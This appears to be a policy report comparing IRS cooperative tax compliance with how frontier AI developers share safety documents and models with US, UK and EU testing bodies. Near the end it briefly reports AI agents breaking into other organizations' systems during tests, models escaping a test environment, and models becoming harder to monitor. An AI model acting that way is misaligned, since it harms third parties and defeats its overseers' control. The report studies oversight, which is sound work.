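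The list is only as reliable as the company's reserves. If the company decides that its deduction is safe and records no reserve, the deduction may never appear on the list. The auditor, who must be satisfied with the reserves, is therefore an important check on what the IRS sees. A list of risks from an AI developer would need a similar check.

### The Compliance Assurance Process, step by step

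Companies file Schedule UTP with the return, and any dispute may still take years to settle after that. *The US Compliance Assurance Process* (de Widt, Mulligan and Oats, 2019) reports that the head of the IRS said in 2003 that auditing a corporate return took five years. The IRS's main attempt to start earlier is the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP), a form of cooperative compliance in which a company and the IRS try to settle the important questions before the company files.

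A company has to apply to CAP every year. For 2027, the IRS (2026) set a deadline of 30 October 2026 and promised answers in February. Applicants need assets of at least $10 million and must not be in an investigation or lawsuit that would limit the IRS's access to their tax records. Publicly traded US corporations can apply, and so can privately held ones that provide quarterly accounts and audited annual accounts with a clean opinion. A new applicant can have no more than three tax years under examination at the start of its first CAP year. A returning applicant can generally have only one filed return and one unfiled return open, which keeps old disputes from accumulating.

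Companies submit a first list of issues with their applications to the IRS's Compliance Assurance Process. The IRS also has a questionnaire about applicants' tax control frameworks. Officials then consider how cooperative the company was in earlier audits and how well its controls work. They may refuse an applicant at their discretion but must give written reasons, according to the IRS manual's section on the programme, *Compliance Assurance Process (CAP)* (2025).

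An accepted company signs a memorandum of understanding that covers one tax year. Only the company's name, taxpayer number and tax year differ between memoranda, which leaves less room for favours than individually negotiated terms would. The IRS assigns the company an account coordinator, who is its single point of contact on federal tax.

The two sides then agree on materiality thresholds, amounts above which the company must disclose an issue. The company must also disclose smaller uncertain positions that would belong on Schedule UTP. Each disclosure must set out the facts, the proposed tax treatment and the law behind it. The IRS can add issues it finds on its own, for instance in the company's securities filings, and makes the final decision on what it reviews.

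Suppose the company completes its reorganization on 1 March 2027. By 31 March it must tell the IRS what it can about the deduction, and by 30 May it must disclose everything. The IRS then usually has 90 days, until 28 August, to agree or disagree, well before the company files its return in 2028. If the IRS agrees, the two sides record this in an issue resolution agreement. If it disagrees, it explains why, and the company can respond in writing. The IRS can then propose a fast-track settlement process, and the company must take part. The company keeps its normal right to appeal.

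This review comes before filing but after the transaction. CAP teams discuss only completed transactions, whose tax treatment no later event can change. According to the IRS's FAQ *Compliance assurance process (CAP)*, the programme is not meant to provide tax advice. By the time the review starts, the company can still change how it reports the reorganization, but it can no longer call it off. A similar review of an AI model, after training and before release, could prevent a bad release but would come too late to address risks from internal deployment.

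Within 30 days of filing, a company officer must declare under penalty of perjury that the company disclosed and resolved all material issues, or describe any exceptions. If everything is in order, the IRS sends the company a letter of full acceptance and aims to finish checking the return within 60 days of filing. If some issues remain open, the letter covers only the resolved ones, and the IRS can examine the others in the usual way. Companies with a good record can move to lighter review. In the lightest phase, Bridge Plus, the company provides supporting documents after the year ends and a draft return 30 days before it files.

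A company that breaks the agreement first meets with the IRS to document the problem and try to resolve it. If this fails, the IRS sends a written notice, and the company must leave the programme if it has not resolved the concerns within 30 days. The IRS may then audit its return in the ordinary way. Grounds for removal include late or incomplete answers, failure to disclose a Schedule UTP item, and "frequently filing claims or requesting appeals". A company keeps its right to appeal, but the IRS may remove it from the programme for using that right too often.

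### Why companies trust the IRS with the information

US law makes tax returns, and the information the IRS collects about them, confidential. An official who wilfully discloses them without authority commits a crime. The IRS manual states that this protection covers everything a company provides in CAP. A company can therefore explain a deal in detail without expecting competitors or journalists to read it. Without this secrecy, early disclosure would have a commercial cost as well as a tax cost, and presumably fewer companies would agree to it.

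The secrecy does not stop the IRS from using a disclosure to demand more tax, and it does not protect the company's own copy of a document. The U.S. Supreme Court said in the Arthur Young case that the securities regulator, or an investor suing under securities law, could obtain the same accrual workpapers.

Secrecy also makes the programme harder to check from outside. Other taxpayers cannot read a company's agreements to see whether officials were too generous, and the Dutch evaluators met the same obstacle. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation provides some outside control by reviewing certain refund claims, including those from CAP companies. Complete secrecy would be harder to defend for AI, because a doubtful deduction rarely puts anyone in danger, but a regulator that learned of a serious flaw in a model might have to warn other developers or the public. The regulator would need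 a confidentiality rule with an exception for such warnings.

### What CAP achieved

The pilot began in December 2005 with 17 companies. *Some Realism About Responsive Tax Administration* (Osofsky, 2012) lists General Motors, Pfizer and Intel among the early participants. In 2011 the IRS made the programme permanent and opened it to large businesses generally, a group of about 250,000 taxpayers. By August 2016 it had 181 participants, fewer than one in a thousand of that group.

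A 2013 audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, found that companies liked CAP but that it was expensive. CAP brought in $2,939 per hour of staff time, compared with $8,448 for traditional audits, as de Widt and colleagues report. CAP cases also took substantially more hours. The inspector general told the IRS to plan a proper evaluation and to consider charging participants a fee.

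The revenue figures probably make CAP look worse than it was. Companies that volunteer for close review may have fewer errors to find, and a company that drops a doubtful deduction before filing may leave nothing for an auditor to collect. This also means nobody could tell from the figures how much tax the programme protected.

In August 2016 the IRS announced that it would accept no new companies into CAP for the following year while it reviewed the programme, citing limited resources. KPMG, an accounting firm that advises large companies on tax, replied that CAP gave officials a valuable view of current business transactions. Officials could presumably use that knowledge in other audits, though nobody seems to have measured the benefit.

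The IRS announced a redesign in 2018 and reopened applications to new companies for 2020. The agency set targets of 90 days to resolve an issue and 60 days to review a filed return, and listed behaviour that would make a company unsuitable, such as failing to disclose a tax shelter. The changes suggest that both sides had been missing deadlines and that some companies had disclosed too little.

There is some evidence that CAP reduced uncertainty. Beck and Lisowsky, in a 2012 working paper that de Widt and colleagues cite, found that participants had reported larger uncertain tax benefits than other companies before they joined, and that the amounts fell afterwards. This is consistent with companies joining because they had a lot to settle, but it does not show whether they paid the right amount of tax.

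Osofsky argues that the IRS used CAP as a reason to monitor large companies less, although the evidence that cooperation produces compliance was ambiguous. She also thinks that opening CAP to every large business wasted staff time on companies that would otherwise not have faced an audit. She says the IRS could have spent that time on random audits, which encourage even companies it never examines to comply.

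She also criticizes CAP for having no meaningful penalty for failing to disclose, which created a "test-drive effect". The ordinary disclosure penalties begin to apply only when a company files its return, and CAP let it see how the IRS reviewed its affairs before then. It could leave a doubtful deduction out of its CAP disclosures, wait to see whether officials asked about it, and still report it properly on the return if they did.

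The present rules partly address this. The IRS can remove a company from the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) for leaving out a material issue, and an officer who knowingly signs a false declaration after the return is filed risks prosecution. But before filing, the IRS can do no more under the agreement than remove the company, which returns it to the system that already applies to most large companies. The IRS also cannot issue a summons through CAP until the company has filed.

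### How officials and companies read each other

De Widt and colleagues studied the relationship itself through nine interviews with senior corporate tax executives and advisers in 2015, and five more with officials and executives in 2015 and 2016. CAP was only one of the subjects, and most interviewees came from the company side, so the study explains companies' motives better than it establishes how common those motives are.

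The regulation scholar Julien Etienne distinguishes five reasons why a firm and a regulator might cooperate: self-interest, respect for legal rules, deference to authority, shared judgement about what is right, and trust built up through good experiences. Each side looks for signals of the other's motives, and the same act can mean different things. A written contract reassures people who care about legal rules. Monitoring seems normal between parties who expect to follow rules, but it can undermine the mutual respect that shared judgement depends on.

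Both sides of CAP appeared to act mainly out of self-interest, but they wanted different things. Companies wanted certainty sooner. The IRS had a wider range of aims, and a prominent one was to save staff time. CAP instead used more of it, and one interviewee called the programme "extremely personnel intensive". This helps to explain why companies could like a programme that the IRS felt it had to stop expanding.

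The study also concludes that motives changed over time. One interviewee recalled that companies at first did not know how much to tell the IRS, while officials wondered, "Am I allowed to ask them for things?" Both sides took a long time to work this out. By the time of the interviews, the IRS's lack of staff had become a bigger concern, and an executive complained that a company could not put off a decision for months while the IRS thought about it. The researchers did not interview the same people repeatedly, so the evidence of change comes from recollections and the programme's history.

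Trust may also have made the rules harder to enforce. According to a 2013 study that de Widt and colleagues cite, the IRS had identified companies in CAP that were not transparent but had never asked one to leave. De Widt and colleagues suggest that officials may have avoided threats because threats undermine trust. The IRS may also have seen little point in removing a company, since it would have returned the company to ordinary audits and lost its early view of the company's affairs.

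Some executives preferred to wait for an ordinary audit, even though the IRS could offer them faster answers through CAP. One said he would not join because he would have to explain every position to an agent: "forget it, I'll do it on audit". Another had heard good reports from participants but had "not seen the benefit" for his own company.

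## Government testing institutes in the United States and Britain

CAISI and the UK AISI cannot summon a company's papers the way the IRS summoned Textron's, so they rely on what developers agree to show them. For a little over a year, though, the US Commerce Department could require AI developers to provide safety-test results.

### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden created that power on 30 October 2023, when he signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence and collect information from it. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security or public health. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the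 requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was probably more than any developer had used when Biden signed the order.

Companies had to report what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how they secured the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and what they had done in response. Until official testing guidance existed, they had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could help someone develop biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself.

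The rule gave officials information about a model but no access to the model itself, roughly the reverse of the agreements that followed. It also applied once a company planned to train a model, whether or not the company released it, so it could have covered models used only internally.

The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun using the Act to obtain safety-test results. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent version of the rule with quarterly reports, but never finished it. No public account seems to exist of which companies reported, what they sent, or whether anyone acted on it, so the one federal attempt to require companies to report is poor evidence for or against such requirements.

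President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Linklaters took this as a sign that he wanted a lighter approach to AI regulation. The federal reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Congress had never passed it as a separate law, so a new president could end it by revoking the order.

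### What the American agreements cover

The US testing institute began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and continued after the change of president. In August 2024 it announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Their central term was access to "major new models from each company prior to and following their public release", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The agreements also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

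In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and directed it towards standards and national security. Its core work on cyber, biological and chemical risks stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware described the five companies with agreements as every major US frontier developer, but that count excludes Meta.

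NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official description of the arrangement. A developer supplies a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't tell whether a model could help build a weapon if it refuses to discuss one. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests, and some tests can take place on classified systems. The developer can use the findings to improve the model but isn't required to. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of models that were still unreleased.

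The announcement is much vaguer about documents. NIST mentions "information-sharing" but lists no document that a developer must hand over and gives no minimum time before release. On this description, CAISI has no right to OpenAI's Capabilities Report, its Safeguards Report or the record of its release decision. The agreements themselves may require more.

Suppose that CAISI tests a model for two weeks and finds that the model cannot break into a well-defended network. The developer's staff got the model to break into one after a month of work with better tools, and their Capabilities Report describes how. CAISI may report that the risk is low if it has only the model, but if it also has the Capabilities Report, it can start from the developer's best result and try to improve on it.

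The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. In their published report, they called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

### What Britain's institute sees

Britain set up its institute in 2023, and it had trouble getting access from the start. At the British government's Bletchley Park summit that November, leading developers backed a plan for governments to test models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet let the institute do this testing, though Google DeepMind had given it some access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was a good idea but very hard to carry out. The developers had not broken any law, and the institute could do little except keep asking for access.

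Access improved later that year, when the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then o1. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had also given testers from both institutes details of how its safeguards worked, known vulnerabilities, internal safeguards reports and the detailed rules on what its models must refuse. It said this let them concentrate on promising lines of attack instead of searching blindly.

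OpenAI said the same month that it had also shown the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of an internal safety monitor, and had switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. It said the work began in May 2025, about two months before it released ChatGPT Agent, one of the products involved.

These are internal safety documents, and the list of known vulnerabilities is very candid. Sharing them shows that developers will give a government body sensitive material when doing so helps them find faults. But both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to share and when. The documents concern how safeguards work, and neither company mentioned sharing the record of a release decision or the objections of staff who thought the model wasn't ready.

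### The June 2026 order and the confidential review

The White House returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems. Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft of a new executive order would have given the government 90 days with a model before wider release, but the final version cut this to 30. Trump signed the order on 2 June as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which is also in the Federal Register.

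The order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could ask whether their models were covered, give the government access to those that were, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get access next. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or pre-approval.

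Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, lets its own staff use it from 10 March, and plans to give it to a few power companies on 1 May and to the public on 1 June, the government could have it from 1 April. That is two months before public release but three weeks after internal deployment began. Thirty days is a maximum, so the developer would also be within the framework if it gave the government the model on 28 April.

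The order names no documents that developers should provide. The Congressional Research Service thinks participants may face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results", so they may give officials some documents in their answers. It also points out that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

The administration presented the framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. Companies outside the meetings did not know what was in the framework, and, according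 to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), US allies would have to guess too.

Most of what is known about the framework comes from anonymous sources. They told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible.

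Testing a nearly final model gives a better idea of what the public will get, but it leaves less time to fix problems and reveals little about the weeks when the company's staff were already using earlier versions. The security measures are more clearly useful, because strict limits on access and a log of every user would work just as well for internal safety documents and would ease some of the worry about leaks.

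Axios reported that companies at the August meeting could not photograph or scan the framework document, and by September they were relying largely on memory. They still had questions about how to approach the government, who would review their models and which models counted. One source said the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they made one. The framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework.

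The IRS also keeps companies' information secret, but it publishes the rules of CAP. A developer that was not at the August meetings had no rules to read before deciding whether to take part, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat developers alike.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA's role because the agency's director both helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Since the tests are classified, no outside expert can notice a mistake.

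### Who tests first

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

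Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute. The company had told the institute that no organization outside the US had access, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. The institute had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, but this did not entitle it to test Mythos 5.1.

A reasonable argument for testing at home first is that if a model can break into most networks, the government responsible for many of them wants time to repair them. But the two institutes could presumably have tested at the same time under the same security rules, as they had with o1. The UK institute would also have been a useful check on a classified American process.

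The British government announced in October that its institute would again test the most powerful models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said it was already evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the resumption of testing as a reversal by Washington, for which Narayan had lobbied. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

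### Is voluntary access enough?

Voluntary agreements are quick to make and easy to change, which is a considerable advantage when a model's abilities change within months. The American institute signed its first two within about a year of its creation, without waiting for Congress, and later extended them to classified testing. In the same period, the Commerce Department failed to finish the permanent version of its reporting rule.

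Companies may also show more to testers who cannot punish them. Developers give the institutes versions of their models without safeguards and, at least in Anthropic's case, lists of known vulnerabilities. A company might hesitate to write such a list if the reader could use it to impose a fine. The testing also helps the companies. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and said it had fixed them within one business day.

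The institutes also have expertise that an ordinary regulator would take years to build. Government specialists know things about weapons and hostile states that a company's staff cannot legally know, so they can judge some test results better. This expertise is probably the strongest reason to keep the institutes even if a regulator later gets the power to demand documents.

But developers' candour depends on the institutes' lack of enforcement powers. If CAISI began passing developers' files to officials who could fine them, developers could stop supplying the files. The Next Web points out that the companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time. A developer that discovered a dangerous capability could legally skip the test and release the model. State laws now impose some reporting duties, but they do not give CAISI any powers. The developers that refuse may also be the ones with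 the most to hide, which was a weakness of cooperative tax schemes too.

The government has some coercive power beyond the agreements. In June 2026 it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they returned. OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 in July. Cooperation is not entirely voluntary for a developer that has just seen two of a competitor's products taken off the market.

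This pressure may persuade developers to take part, as the threat of an audit persuaded Dutch companies to join horizontal monitoring. But it is a poor substitute for a rule. Those companies knew what they had to disclose and could expect an answer if they did. A developer that shares worrying test results with US officials cannot tell whether they will welcome the disclosure or block its model, and completing the review earns it no formal assurance. It therefore has a reason to take part but disclose as little as possible.

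Politics has also affected the reviewers. The White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director after four days. The Washington Post reported that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, which was in a wider dispute with the administration. Conflicts of interest are a legitimate concern for a government, but most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Burns had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job, and his removal may make others in his position more reluctant to do the same.

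The Next Web puts CAISI's staff at fewer than 200, without giving a source, while the companies it tests employ tens of thousands of researchers. Even a much larger staff would struggle to examine every model fully in 30 days. This is a good reason to ask for documents, since reviewers who can read what a company has already tried do not have to spend the first week rediscovering it. But reading the documents critically also takes time, and a safety case from a company with hundreds of specialists could occupy a small team for the full 30 days.

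### Proposals for a stronger system

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Industry money could pay for more staff and for salaries closer to those at the companies under review. A body outside government would also be harder for the White House to reorganize.

A standards body could work even though developers would be paying their own examiners, since companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts. Audits work as well as they do partly because the law requires them and because a bad opinion has consequences, and a standards body would need similar support. If developers could choose whether to pay, or leave after an unfavourable report, the body would have the weaknesses of the present agreements plus a financial reason to be lenient. A compulsory levy on all frontier developers would be safer. The body would also need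 a right to see internal safety documents, since money alone would not solve the problem CAISI has now.

The Federation of American Scientists prefers assessors who are financially independent of developers. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work for the Defense Department and have secure buildings and technical staff. The centres would check the evaluation standards, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation acknowledges that this would take extra time and resources but considers that manageable. Its proposal would improve the tests but would not by itself require developers to undergo them.

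The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA their most capable models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to do so before first releasing a model and before deploying a substantially modified one. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before going ahead. The bill's sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

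The bill would restore and extend the 2023 order's requirements and add access to the model, but it would leave some gaps. "Information about" safety tests could mean the full results or a two-page summary, depending on Commerce's regulations. A developer could also release its model if the government missed its deadline. That would protect companies from endless delay, as CAP's 90-day target was meant to do, but an understaffed reviewer would end up approving models by default.

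At the start of December 2026, the federal system was still voluntary, and so was the accord on outside auditors that six technology companies had signed at the White House in September. If Congress doesn't pass the November bill before it lapses in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the incoming Congress. If they all supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding regulation, would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

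Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, thinks a standalone bill will be hard to pass for this reason. He sees better prospects for narrower measures that already have support in both parties, possibly including mandatory reports to Congress on AI incidents. Such reports would cover failures that had already happened, without giving anyone the developer's own risk assessment beforehand.

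## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union has binding rules of the kind that Congress has not passed. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice routinely send some internal safety documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can also demand others from any developer that the rules cover.

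The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause harm across the EU. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties briefly, and the Code turns them into detailed commitments. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

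### What signatories send

The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* centres on two documents. One is the Safety and Security Framework, which is much like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In it, the company describes how it assesses risks, how much risk it will accept and what safeguards it will need as its models improve. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning.

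The Model Report usually covers a single model. It must contain:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it, and how people use it, including to develop other models
- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to go ahead
- all test results that bear on systemic risk, with an explanation of how staff ran and scored the tests and how they drew out the model's best performance
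- the safeguards and their limitations, and the measures against theft
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any
- a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

This is far more than a system card normally contains. It would have to include the kind of detail about elicitation that Anthropic kept in an internal report in 2024. The company must also attach at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. The samples must be random, so the company cannot pick only the reassuring ones.

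The account of the release decision must explain how the company reached the decision and whether outsiders influenced it, but the Code doesn't require the company to include the original minutes or memos, or to mention staff who objected. Signatories do have to keep track of their key decisions and provide evidence of them if the AI Office asks.

### When the documents arrive

Suppose a developer plans to release its first model with systemic risk in the EU on 1 June 2027. It must approve its framework at least two weeks earlier, by 18 May, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, by 25 May. But the Model Report, which contains the test results, is due only "by the time" the developer places the model on the market, so the developer can send it on the morning of 1 June and release the model that afternoon.

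If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may also take up to 15 more business days, until 22 June, to send the full report. In the meantime it must provide an interim report that justifies the risks, explains the decision to go ahead and describes any important changes to the overall risks from AI. The developer can leave most of the test results for the full report.

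The AI Office has no guaranteed time to read the Model Report before release, and the developer does not have to wait for its approval. An official would need much longer than a morning to check the report's hundreds of samples and its detailed argument about acceptable risk. The AI Office receives the developer's framework about a week before release at the latest, but the framework is a general policy that an established developer will already have.

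The AI Office may at least know that a model exists before its release. According to the European Commission, developers must notify the Office "without delay" of models with systemic risk that they plan to place on the EU market. The Office can then ask for an early copy of the Model Report, and a developer that wants a good relationship with the Office might agree. If a developer released a model in the United States in May and in the EU in June, the Model Report would be due only in June.

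Redactions are a smaller problem. A signatory may remove material from the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. An American developer might have to omit results from CAISI's classified tests, but it could not remove an embarrassing result to protect its business. The public may get only a summary, from which the company can remove commercial secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards.

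Signatories must also keep the report up to date. If a developer gives its model new tools that materially change what it can do, the developer must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. It then has five business days to send the update, so the AI Office may again see it after release. A serious incident or near miss can also require an update "within a reasonable amount of time". For each of its most capable models, the developer must send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

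The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are firmer. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the report can still be late if the developer is slow to notice.

### A demand for documents, step by step

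The Commission can also demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, test a model itself under Article 92 and impose fines under Article 101. It can also use these powers on developers that have not signed the Code. A request for documents must state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

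In the example, the AI Office reads the Model Report in June 2027. The developer concludes in the report that its model cannot break into well-defended networks, but in several of the samples, testers stopped the model after an hour. On 1 July the AI Office asks for the complete test logs and the memo in which managers approved the release. The Commission has no standard deadline for replies, so suppose it allows four weeks. The developer may ask for more time if it gives good reasons.

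If a developer sends the Commission only some of the logs, the Commission can decide to test the model under Article 92 of the AI Act, following the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The decision has to specify what access the Commission needs, by what technical means and by when. The access can include the source code, the weights and the systems that run the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

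Outside experts can carry out the tests for the Commission. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous year. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether the objection is serious enough to end the appointment.

If the Commission suspects that the developer broke the rules, it can open formal proceedings and send preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission either closes the case or issues a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for failing to provide the documents it requested.

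If testing takes two months and the preliminary findings follow in November, the Commission could hardly impose a fine before the end of 2027, more than six months after release. Its rules allow faster action in an emergency.

 

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and enough evidence to find provisionally that the developer has broken the Act.

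The Commission can use this power before release only if it has evidence by then, however, and the Model Report normally arrives too late to provide it. An employee of the developer might supply it through the whistleblower tool that the Commission has set up, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An early Article 91 request might also work, but a developer could dispute the AI Office's right to demand documents about a model that is not yet on the market.

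### The requests of 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The UK AISI, which has no power over developers, had already tested Mythos.

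The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but the press had reported them by the 26th.) Developers have a legal duty to answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, even though the requests were titled "Simple request for information". If a developer does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

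Some of the questions were about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission sent separate requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies.

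Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August, but by 9 October OpenAI and Anthropic were known to be among them, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both companies' agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, and both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public. The AI Office considered the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report. If that is right, the power to demand documents has already proved useful, because the companies had left out information the AI Office wanted.

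According to a press report summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies in November for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, and there were no reports of a fine or a finding of breach by early December. Neither the requests nor the replies appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies sent original test reports and decision records or wrote new summaries for the AI Office.

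Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test environment. Many of its duties concern models on the market, but one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

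The Code supports her reading, since signatories commit to assessing risks and reporting incidents before and after release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law it is based on. If a court took the narrower view, the AI Office would lose much of its power to demand documents about the period before release, when a model can already do damage, as the 2026 incidents showed.

### Who else can read the documents

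Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information, including business secrets, and the Code extends this protection to everything signatories send. Experts who test models for the Commission must accept the same duty and maintain suitable security. In May a spokesman promised that the Commission would take any necessary precautions with access to models, but gave no details.

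Once the Commission opens a case, a developer that faces a fine can have a few named outside lawyers and experts read the Commission's file, usually without redactions. The file may contain other companies' documents. These advisers cannot show the confidential parts to the developer, and the Commission can withhold a document altogether if disclosure would do too much harm.

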